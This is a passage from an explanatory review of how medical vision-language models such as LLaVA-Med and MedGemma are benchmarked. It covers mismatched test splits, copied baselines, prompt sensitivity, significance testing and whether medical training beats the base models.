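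LLaVA-Med may have been unable to answer the PMC-VQA questions in either test. One score, 24.7%, is what guessing would give, and the other, 30.5%, is about what always answering B would give. The scores could differ because the model chose different letters more often in each test, or because the two programs handled replies without a letter differently. Chen and colleagues don't describe their parser.

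### Several models called LLaVA-Med

Both papers label the model "LLaVA-Med-7B", which doesn't identify the checkpoint. The LLaVA-Med paper reports results for several 7B versions, some of them trained further on the datasets used to test them. Yan and colleagues used a later version, LLaVA-Med 1.5, in their test with invented findings.

The *MedGemma Technical Report* includes a LLaVA-Med score of 86.8% on SLAKE's closed-ended questions, while Chen and colleagues report 48.6% for the same type of question. The higher score is for a version with a different image encoder and further training on SLAKE. The MedGemma team explains this in the text, but a reader who copied only the number would think LLaVA-Med was almost as good as MedGemma, which scored 87.6%.

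Some researchers use the name LLaVA-Med for a design rather than a particular set of weights. *Unified Medical Image Tokenizer for Autoregressive Synthesis and Understanding* (2025) describes "LLaVA-Med variants" that have other image encoders and were trained on the data that Chen and colleagues made for HuatuoGPT-Vision. Their scores are little help in judging the original LLaVA-Med. Researchers can avoid this confusion by giving the exact name and version of the weights they downloaded.

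### Several test sets called VQA-RAD

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) uses only the closed-ended questions in VQA-RAD's official test set. *MISS* (2024) treats VQA-RAD as having no test set and sets aside 451 of its questions for testing. The official test set also has 451 questions, but they may not be the same ones.

Google has used at least three other versions. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* reports closed-ended accuracy on all three for Med-Gemini and on two for the general model Gemini Ultra.

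| Test questions | Med-Gemini (%) | Gemini Ultra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Split from the paper on ELIXR, an earlier Google model; X-rays only | 78.8 | Not reported |
| Google's balanced split, X-rays only | 78.1 | 62.4 |
| Google's balanced split, with X-rays, CT and MRI | 69.7 | 64.9 |

Adding CT and MRI lowers Med-Gemini's accuracy by 8.4 points but raises Gemini Ultra's by 2.5, so Med-Gemini's lead shrinks from 15.7 points to 4.8. Correcting every score by the same amount would therefore not make results from different splits comparable.

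It can be hard to tell which split a paper used. The *MedGemma Technical Report* cites Google's balanced split in the text but the ELIXR split in the heading of its results table, and its list of test sets gives 2,248 questions for VQA-RAD, which is the whole dataset. The Med-Gemini scores it lists match those on the balanced split with all three image types, which shows that it used that split.

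Papers also report different test set sizes for SLAKE. *Dragonfly* (2024) uses only the 1,061 English test questions. *Unified Medical Image Tokenizer* lists 2,094 validation questions and 2,099 test questions, while *Auditing medical multi-agent AI* lists 2,099 for validation and 2,094 for testing. One of these two papers may have swapped the numbers or the sets themselves.

### MedGemma's scores with their metrics

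MedGemma 4B's published scores on VQA-RAD and SLAKE range from 49.9 to 87.6, depending on the questions and the metric.

| Published by | Dataset and questions | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma team | VQA-RAD, Google's balanced split | Token F1 | 49.9 |
| MedGemma team | VQA-RAD, Google's balanced split, closed-ended only | Accuracy | 69.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | VQA-RAD, official 451 | Accuracy, with an LLM judge for open-ended questions | 72.5 |
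| MedGemma team | SLAKE, English | Token F1 | 72.3 |
| MedGemma team | SLAKE, English, closed-ended only | Accuracy | 87.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | SLAKE, English and Chinese | Accuracy, with an LLM judge for open-ended questions | 76.4 |

On VQA-RAD, MedGemma scored 49.9 by token F1 and 72.5 in Xu and colleagues' test, which used a judge. Token F1 gives only partial credit for many answers that a judge would accept, so the 22.6-point difference doesn't mean that MedGemma did better in Xu and colleagues' test. The two overall scores on SLAKE, 72.3 and 76.4, are close, but the tests differed in both the metric and the language of the questions.

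The different splits may also have given MedGemma an unfair advantage in Xu and colleagues' test. MedGemma's training data includes 1,391 VQA-RAD question-answer pairs, which exclude the test questions in Google's split but could include questions from the official test set. If the two splits are unrelated, the training data would contain about 62% of the official test questions, or 279 of 451.

The scores are consistent with an overlap between MedGemma's training questions and the official test set. MedGemma scored 72.5% on all the official questions but only 69.1% on the closed-ended questions from Google's split, even though the official set includes open-ended questions, which are usually harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on all the official questions (68.5%) than on Google's closed-ended ones (70.2%). The difference between the two models could also come from the prompts or the judge.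 Comparing MedGemma's training questions with the official test set would show whether they overlap.

### Copying old baselines into a new table

Running dozens of models is expensive, so researchers often test only their own model and copy the other scores from earlier papers. The gap between a new model and a copied baseline then includes any effect of the change in protocol. If s(M, P) is the score of model M under protocol P, the published gap is:

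s(new, P₂) − s(old, P₁) = [s(new, P₂) − s(old, P₂)] + [s(old, P₂) − s(old, P₁)]

The first bracket is the real difference between the models under the new protocol. The second is how much the old model's score would change if the researchers retested it under that protocol.

*Learning from Medical Entity Trees* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares its 7B model with four medical models. All 24 scores for those four match Xu and colleagues' to the decimal, so they are almost certainly copies, although the table doesn't mark them as such. The scores for two general models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, do not match, which suggests Lin and colleagues ran these models themselves. Their results therefore give an estimate of the second bracket. The next table shows how many points higher or lower each general model scored in Lin and colleagues' test than in Xu and colleagues'.

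| Dataset | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Medical | +5.4 | −1.2 |
| VQA-RAD | −2.4 | −3.8 |
| SLAKE | −5.8 | −2.1 |
| PathVQA | −5.3 | −7.8 |
| PMC-VQA | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| OmniMedVQA | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Average | −1.1 | −2.6 |

Lin and colleagues report an average of 69.2% for their model and 67.7% for Lingshu-7B, a lead of 1.5 points. The change in protocol lowered the general models' averages by about the same amount, so copying Lingshu's scores may have understated the new model's lead. On PathVQA, the new model trails Lingshu by 15.4 points, of which perhaps 5 to 8 come from the protocol.

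However, the lead depends entirely on MMMU-Medical, where the new model scores 73.8% and Lingshu 54.0%. Without that dataset, Lingshu is ahead by 2.2 points. Lin and colleagues list 150 questions for MMMU-Medical, while Xu and colleagues list 1,927. One of the copied scores, 39.8% for a model called BioMediX2, cannot come from a single run on 150 questions, because 59 correct answers would give 39.3% and 60 would give 40.0%. The claim that the new model is best therefore depends on comparing scores from different sets of questions.

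Copied scores can be useful if the paper handles them openly. The *MedGemma Technical Report* marks each copied score with a symbol and leaves the VQA-RAD scores blank for models that other teams tested on a different split. It also leaves out the very high scores of the LLaVA-Tri model because the published methods were not detailed enough for a comparison.

### Baselines in recent model reports

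The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, from April 2026, seems to reuse the team's earlier scores for the original MedGemma 4B. The scores match those in the 2025 report on SLAKE, VQA-RAD and all seven image classification tests, even though the team had since changed its prompts. Using the older prompts for the older model is defensible, since the team had chosen them for it. But if the scores were reused, the fall on SLAKE from 72.3 for the original to 59.8 for MedGemma 1.5 reflects both a new model and a new prompt. The team attributes the fall to the new model's broader range of abilities.

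The eye disease test, EyePACS, may have changed too. The 2025 report describes 3,161 test images and the 2026 report describes 3,614, yet both give the original model a score of 64.9%. MedGemma 1.5 scored 76.8%. If 3,614 is not a typing error, the two models' scores come from different sets of images.

Some reports mix copied and new scores. In *Hulu-Med*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare their model with 46 others on 30 benchmarks. For at least one benchmark, which has several images per question, they took the commercial models' scores from the original study. They ran their own 7B model three times and report statistically significant leads on several datasets. Repeated runs measure the random variation in a model's answers but can't detect a difference in protocol.

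*From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (September 2026) gives the split, the number of questions and the scoring rule next to each result, a format other papers could copy. For example, its base model scored 55.56% by exact match on 1,053 questions from SLAKE's validation set. From these details, readers can see that the score is not comparable with any of the SLAKE scores above.

### What shared toolkits fix

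MedEvalKit, Xu and colleagues' evaluation toolkit, covers 16 benchmarks with 152,066 questions and reports. It standardizes the test questions, the prompt for each question type, answer clean-up, the scoring rules and the judge. If Chen and colleagues had used it, the 18-point gap on PathVQA would probably not have appeared.

MultiMedEval is another toolkit for evaluating medical VLMs, while VLMEvalKit and LMMs-Eval are for VLMs in general. Xu and colleagues argue that general toolkits include too few medical datasets and are hard to use with medical models. They built an alternative, so they have an interest in this argument, but missing datasets are a real obstacle.

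A toolkit can't be used to determine which checkpoint "LLaVA-Med" refers to in a paper, or whether a model's developers trained it on the test questions. MedEvalKit's scores for open-ended questions also depend on GPT-4.1, a commercial model that OpenAI could change or withdraw. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's judgments with people's on 100 randomly chosen responses and found 98% agreement. With a sample this small, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 7%.

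Researchers who use a toolkit should therefore publish its version, any settings they changed, the exact checkpoints and the models' answers. They should also rerun at least one or two baselines from the paper they want to compare with. If the new scores match the published ones on every dataset, copying the paper's other scores is reasonably safe.

### The objection to a common prompt

A toolkit that gives every model the same prompt may favour models whose training data used similar wording. MedEvalKit's instruction for multiple-choice questions is the same one that Chen and colleagues took from LLaVA, a general model. Xu and colleagues included LLaVA's instruction data in Lingshu's training, so Lingshu may have been trained on many examples of this format. MedEvalKit reduces the problem by placing each question in the tested model's chat template (the markers that separate the user's words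 from the model's), but the instruction is the same for every model.

The MedGemma team chose prompts for MedGemma 1.5 by hand, using training and validation questions, and found that changing a prompt sometimes had a significant effect on the score. A test with someone else's prompt could therefore underestimate the model.

Prompts chosen for MedGemma could put other models at a disadvantage. In the same report, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro score within 3.4 points of each other on all four chest X-ray classification tests, but their RadGraph F1 scores for written reports are 7.4 and 20.8, respectively. The two models seem about equally good at recognising the conditions, so much of the gap in RadGraph F1 may come from how they responded to the request for a report.

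When developers choose their own prompts, a team that tries 50 will usually report a higher score than a team that tries two. A fairer test would run each model twice, once with a prompt shared by all models and once with a prompt chosen for that model, allowing every model the same number of attempts on the same validation questions. If the ranking is the same both times, the choice of prompt doesn't affect the conclusion; otherwise, the paper should report both rankings.

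## Comparing a medical model with its base model

MedGemma 4B correctly answers 69.1% of the closed-ended questions in Google's VQA-RAD split, compared with 48.7% for its base model, Gemma 3 4B. Developers usually conclude from two such scores that the medical training helped, because the medical model scored higher on the same test.

Two accuracy percentages alone can't show that a model learned medicine from its medical training. The difference between them must be larger than chance could produce, and the test must suit both models equally, which a shared prompt may not ensure. The models must also differ only in their medical training, and that training must have taught medicine rather than the test's format. Even MedGemma and Gemma differ in more than medical training. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, medical images had a weight of only 10% in the main pretraining stage,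 so MedGemma also received a lot of extra general training. A strict control would be a copy of Gemma trained for just as long without the medical images.

Jeong and colleagues reviewed the nine papers that introduced the medical models in their study. Six compared the medical model with its base model, two partly accounted for the effect of the prompt, and none tested whether the difference between the two models was statistically significant.

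### Sixteen comparisons with a prompt chosen for each model

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on pairs of models that differ only in medical training. An extended version in 2025 added questions about clinical notes, three more text-only models and a comparison after fine-tuning, but left the zero-shot results for VLMs unchanged.

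The two medical VLMs compared are LLaVA-Med, whose base model is the first version of LLaVA, and Med-Flamingo, whose base model is OpenFlamingo. Each pair answered closed-ended questions from eight test sets (VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA and five subjects of MMMU-Medical), for a total of 16 comparisons.

The researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules that builds a prompt from interchangeable parts. It varies details such as the capitalization of "Question", the punctuation after it, the brackets around the option letters and the breaks between options, without changing the meaning. For each model and test set, they drew ten formats at random, added one written by hand, and kept the format with the highest accuracy on validation questions. They used greedy decoding and scored replies by exact match, counting a reply as wrong if it matched more than one option.

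The significance test was a paired bootstrap. A program draws questions at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the test set. It then subtracts the base model's accuracy on that sample from the medical model's. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. The medical model wins if the whole interval is above zero and loses if the whole interval is below zero. Otherwise the result is a tie. The test is paired because both models are scored on the same questions in every sample, so an unusually hard sample affects both.

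| Comparison | Wins for the medical model | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 1 of 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Med-Flamingo | 0 of 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Both pairs | 6.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Both pairs, constrained decoding | 6.3% | 87.5% | 6.3% |

One win in 16 is about what chance would produce. If medical training had no effect, 16 tests at the 5% level would give an average of 0.4 significant wins and 0.4 significant losses. Three losses are more than expected by chance, but only one remains with constrained decoding, so the medical models may have lost partly because they gave answers in the wrong form.

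### How the win rate rises to 62.5%

Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison the way they believe developers often do it. They chose the prompt for the medical model alone, gave the same prompt to the base model, and counted any higher accuracy as a win. The medical VLMs' win rate rose from 6.3% (1 comparison) to 62.5% (10 comparisons).

Even ten wins out of 16 would be weak evidence that one model is better. If every comparison must have a winner, two equally good models win eight each on average, and each has about a 23% chance of winning ten or more.

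Even when the prompts stay the same, ignoring statistical significance can greatly change how often a medical model appears to beat its base model. When the prompts included three worked examples, LLaVA-Med had higher raw accuracy than LLaVA in five of eight comparisons, but the difference was significant in only one.

The text-only model Clinical-Camel shows the prompt's effect most clearly. With three worked examples and a prompt chosen separately for each model, it beat its base model, Llama 2 70B, on none of 11 sets of medical questions and lost on four. When both models used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, it won on six and lost on none. On one set, the two models' chosen prompts had the same instruction and, apart from the worked examples, differed mainly in formatting. One put the word "Question" between asterisks with an equals sign after it, and the other used hash marks and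 a colon.

### Limits of the study

Both medical VLMs date from 2023 and were trained mostly on PubMed papers, so the results may not apply to MedGemma or Lingshu, which had far more varied medical data. The study also leaves out open-ended questions, where the researchers accept that medical training could help more. The test is not strictly zero-shot, because the researchers used labelled questions to choose the prompts.

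The high share of ties is partly due to small test sets. Each MMMU-Medical subject has only 25 test questions, and these subjects make up 10 of the 16 comparisons. Almost all ten were ties, which means only that the test could not detect a difference.

Each subject also has only five validation questions, too few to choose among 11 prompt formats. If all 11 formats had a true accuracy of 50% and their results were independent, the best one would score 84% on average by luck. With 500 validation questions, it would average about 53.5%. The search therefore picked a format almost at random on MMMU-Medical.

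Comparing a matched pair also doesn't show what the medical model learned. Without worked examples, Clinical-Camel beat Llama 2 70B on seven of eight sets of questions about clinical notes. Jeong and colleagues warn that this gain may be overstated, because this version of Llama 2 had no instruction tuning, while Clinical-Camel's training included conversations. With three worked examples, which show the expected format, Clinical-Camel won on none of three sets and lost on two. The longest notes, on which it had gained most, did not fit into that test, so the format may not explain the whole gain.

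After fine-tuning on each dataset's own training questions, the medical VLMs won one of six comparisons, tied four and lost one. The text-only medical models did better on medical knowledge questions, winning 53.8% of comparisons and losing none, but their average gain was only 1.6 points.

### How large a difference has to be

For an accuracy p measured on n questions, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy, this gives ±20 points for 25 questions and ±10 for 100.

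The last column of the table gives the margin for the difference between two models, assuming that they are about equally accurate and that one is right and the other wrong on 30% of the questions.

| Test set | Questions | Margin for one accuracy of 50% (points) | Margin for the difference between two models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MMMU-Medical subject | 25 | ±19.6 | ±21.5 |
| One of McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks | 100 | ±9.8 | ±10.7 |
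| VQA-RAD, closed-ended, without duplicates | 272 | ±5.9 | ±6.5 |
| SLAKE, closed-ended | 415 | ±4.8 | ±5.3 |
| PathVQA, closed-ended | 3,391 | ±1.7 | ±1.8 |

On a test of 25 questions, a medical model would need to lead its base model by more than 20 percentage points to count as better. Most of the improvements that developers report are smaller than that.

The margins of error for SLAKE and VQA-RAD are probably wider than those in the table, because several questions share an image. Jeong and colleagues resampled individual questions, which treats errors on the same image as unrelated. Resampling images and keeping all the questions about each image together would be safer.

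McNemar's test is a quick alternative to the bootstrap when two models, or two prompts, face the same questions. It uses only the questions on which exactly one of them is right. If b is the number that only the second gets right and c the number that only the first gets right, then:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. McLaughlin and colleagues found that MedGemma classified 56 of 100 chest X-rays correctly when pneumonia was option A and 75 when it was option B, so b − c is 19. The two accuracies aren't enough to calculate c, the number of X-rays that changed from right to wrong, but c can't be more than 25 because only 25 answers were wrong with the second prompt. This sets a lower limit for z.

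| Overlap between the two sets of correct answers | c | b | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 0 | 19 | 4.4 |
| As small as the two accuracies allow | 25 | 44 | 2.3 |
| As small as the accuracies and F1 scores allow | 6 | 25 | 3.4 |

The difference is therefore significant whatever the overlap, with z at least 2.3. The last row gives a better limit, because the F1 scores show that MedGemma never reported pneumonia in a healthy patient with either prompt. Its answers can have changed only for the 50 X-rays with pneumonia, and it got only six of those right with the first prompt.

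This calculation assumes that only one pair of prompts was tested. Six prompts make 15 pairs, and the largest difference among them will often be due to chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, which raises the required z to about 2.9 for 15 pairs. A z of 3.4 is still significant after this correction, but a z of 2.3 is not.

### Automated prompt optimisation

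A person can try only a few prompts by hand. In *Prompt Triage*, Singhvi, Bikia and colleagues (2025) used software to search for better ones. They tested ten models on five tasks, starting from handwritten prompts that asked the model to reason step by step. They then used four optimisers to try to improve each prompt with 500 labelled training examples. Three of the optimisers can add worked examples to the prompt, while the fourth, GEPA, only rewrites the instructions. They ran each optimiser three times with different training examples and averaged the test scores.

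The table shows how many points each model gained with its best optimiser. Scores are out of 100, but the measure varies by task, including F1 for endoscopy and chest X-rays and exact match for skin tone.

| Model | VQA-RAD | Endoscopy | Chest X-ray | Skin tone | Skin diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | +15.6 | +15.8 | +4.8 | +45.2 | +17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | +0.4 | −2.3 | +5.8 | +25.4 | +15.4 |
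| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | +7.6 | +5.7 | +7.8 | +83.2 | +9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | +0.3 | +12.1 | −2.6 | +19.9 | +16.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +9.3 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +34.7 | +8.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | −2.7 | −1.3 | −4.8 | +63.8 | +21.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +2.5 | +14.6 | +11.8 | +42.7 | +14.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.7 | +14.6 | +12.0 | +17.9 | +17.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | +13.9 | +6.5 | +0.9 | +53.8 | +14.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | +12.8 | +6.2 | +1.6 | +72.0 | +16.7 |

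Scores rose in 45 of the 50 cases. Singhvi and colleagues report a median improvement of 53%, but this is relative to the starting score, which was often very low. The median absolute gain is about 12 points. This is a slight overestimate because the best optimiser was chosen by its test score.

The largest gains probably have little to do with interpreting images. In the skin tone task, the model chooses among three codes, "12", "34" and "56", so guessing would be right about a third of the time. MedGemma started at 1.9% and Qwen2.5-VL 32B at 0%, which suggests that their answers were not in the format that exact-match scoring requires. One optimised prompt explains that "12" stands for skin types I and II. The researchers describe MedGemma's rise to 65.7% as a change from near-random to clinically meaningful performance, but its starting score was far below random.

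Three of the five cases without a gain are MedGemma's, although the paper's text reports a lower score after optimisation for only one model, Llama 3.2 11B. MedGemma may already have been trained on questions like the handwritten ones, unlike its base model, which gained on every task. Optimisation therefore changes how much medical training appears to help.

| Task | MedGemma's lead over Gemma 3 4B, handwritten prompt (points) | Lead with each model's best optimiser (points) |
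|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | +29.1 | +17.1 |
| Endoscopy | +16.8 | +4.8 |
| Chest X-ray | +26.1 | +13.0 |
| Skin tone | −34.6 | −5.5 |
| Skin diagnosis | −5.8 | +7.4 |

Optimising the prompts for both models removes between 40% and 70% of MedGemma's lead on the first three tasks and puts the base model ahead on skin diagnosis. The remaining leads on endoscopy and skin diagnosis may be due to chance, because three runs give intervals of 7 to 14 points either side of each score. On VQA-RAD, MedGemma may also have benefited from training on some of the official test questions.

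None of the optimised scores is strictly zero-shot, because even GEPA's instructions depend on 500 labelled images. A hospital with that many labelled images could also use them to fine-tune the model.

### One prompt, the best prompt or the average

An evaluator comparing a medical model with its base model can give both the same prompt, search for the best prompt for each, or average over many prompts. On McLaughlin and colleagues' pneumonia images, with one-word answers, MedGemma's lead over Gemma ranges from 0 to 57 points depending on which prompt both models get. The lead is 20 points when each model gets its best prompt and 24 points when averaged over all six prompts.

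Testing with a single prompt takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, and it is the right choice if a hospital's software will always use that wording. It is the weakest of the three policies for supporting a general claim about medical training, because the wording may suit one model better than the other.

Choosing the best prompt for each model comes closer to measuring what the models can do, because it keeps an unfamiliar format from lowering the base model's score. But it requires labelled data. A few hundred validation questions are enough to distinguish good formats from those that score well by chance, but five are too few. Choosing the best prompt can also make a prompt-sensitive model look better than it would be in use, since a doctor will not try 11 formats before asking about a scan.

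Averaging over prompts needs no labelled data, so it can be part of a strict zero-shot test. The average estimates how well a model does when someone words the question in an ordinary way, and the spread across prompts shows how much the wording matters. The average depends on which prompts the evaluator includes, so one prompt that causes refusals can lower it considerably, as the direct question did for Gemma. The bootstrap has to keep all the answers about an image together, because six prompts on 100 images give 600 answers but only 100 independent cases.

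The best main result for a zero-shot claim that medical training helped is each model's average score over a set of prompts written before the test. Comparing the models, each with its own best prompt, is a useful check. If the medical model leads on average but not with the best prompts, the training probably made it easier to prompt without adding much medical ability.

### Evidence for and against newer medical models

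MedGemma's developers provide some of the strongest evidence that medical training helps. The table compares their model with Gemma 3 4B on six image tests, three of which use datasets that the developers kept out of MedGemma's training.

| Test | Measure | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Dataset new to MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS (retinal photographs) | Accuracy | 14.4 | 64.9 | No |
| PathMCQA (tissue images) | Accuracy | 37.1 | 69.8 | No |
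| SLAKE, closed-ended | Accuracy | 53.0 | 87.6 | No |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | F1 | 32.6 | 48.1 | Yes |
| ChestX-ray14 (chest X-rays) | F1 | 32.0 | 50.1 | Yes |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Accuracy | 22.3 | 24.4 | Yes |

The gains of 15.5 and 18.1 points on the two new X-ray datasets are hard to explain by memory of the test's source, but they don't measure skill alone, because F1 also depends on how readily a model answers "yes". Gemma 3 27B scored lower than the 4B version on both datasets, which would be strange if F1 measured only knowledge. The medical and base models also had different decoding settings and opening instructions. On MedXpertQA-MM, the lead of 2.1 points is within the margin of error of about 2.6. On EyePACS, Gemma's 14.4% is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so part of the 50-point gain may come from fixing a format problem or a bias towards certain answers.

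The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* shows a similar pattern. MedGemma 1.5 beats Gemma 3 4B by 13.6 points at classifying MRI volumes and by 6.6 points at classifying CT volumes, but the test scans come from the same sources as its training scans.

MedGemma's results are mixed outside its developers' own tests. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested models on wound photographs they had not seen before, and neither of two MedGemma versions did better than Gemma 3. The commercial chatbots ChatGPT and Claude scored highest, at 72.5% and 62.1%. This result doesn't contradict the gains on X-rays, because wound care differs from most of MedGemma's training data and the questions also covered treatment decisions.

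Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, compared 18 models from several families. They used a mixed-effects model rather than counting wins. This statistical method estimates one average difference while accounting for how hard each dataset is and how strong each model family is. They also tested the models after light adaptation, which trains a small added part on labelled data and leaves most of the model unchanged. A negative number in the table means the medical models did better.

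| Models compared | Task and measure | General models minus medical models (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group adapted | Diagnosis, AUROC × 100 | −4 | −11 to 3 |
| Neither group adapted | VQA, accuracy | −7 | −12 to −1 |
| Only general models adapted | Diagnosis, AUROC × 100 | +18 | 5 to 31 |
| Only general models adapted | VQA, accuracy | +9 | 3 to 14 |
| Both adapted, unfamiliar types of image | Diagnosis, AUROC × 100 | +5 | −1 to 11 |
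| Both adapted, unfamiliar types of image | VQA, accuracy | +6 | 0 to 11 |

Only the first two rows compare models without task-specific training, and the medical models score higher in both, clearly for VQA. This differs from Jeong and colleagues' result for two likely reasons. Zhong and colleagues included Lingshu and MedGemma, which are newer and were trained on more medical data. Pooling the datasets also makes an average lead of 7 points detectable, whereas it would count as a tie on a test of 25 questions.

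Some of that lead may come from exposure to the test datasets, as Lingshu's gains on SLAKE and PathVQA probably do. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Their pairs are also less closely matched than Jeong and colleagues'. They compare LLaVA-Med with LLaVA 1.5, a later model than the one LLaVA-Med is based on, and MedSigLIP has more than four times as many parameters as the SigLIP model they pair it with.

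The advantage of the adapted general models matters to a hospital that has labelled images, but it is not evidence about zero-shot accuracy. The last two rows suggest that specialisation has a drawback, because the general models did at least as well as the medical ones when both had the same adaptation and the image type was rare in medical training data.

The choice of questions can reverse the result even for the same two models. Zhong and colleagues found that medical models had a particularly clear lead in the LLaVA family. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) also compared LLaVA 1.5 with LLaVA-Med, but used questions designed to expose invented findings, and LLaVA 1.5 did better on every type of image. This may be because LLaVA-Med tends to answer "yes", which would lower its score on questions about things that aren't in the image. Qwen3-VL also beat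 MedGemma in that test, but MedGemma is based on Gemma 3, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of medical training.

The same problem affects comparisons that favour medical models. *ClinFusion* (2026) reports that its 8B and 32B medical models beat Gemini 3 Flash on six of eight image benchmarks, including VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA. Such results can help a buyer choose between ClinFusion and Gemini if the benchmark questions resemble the buyer's own. They can't show how much the medical training contributed, because the models also differ in size, design and other training data.
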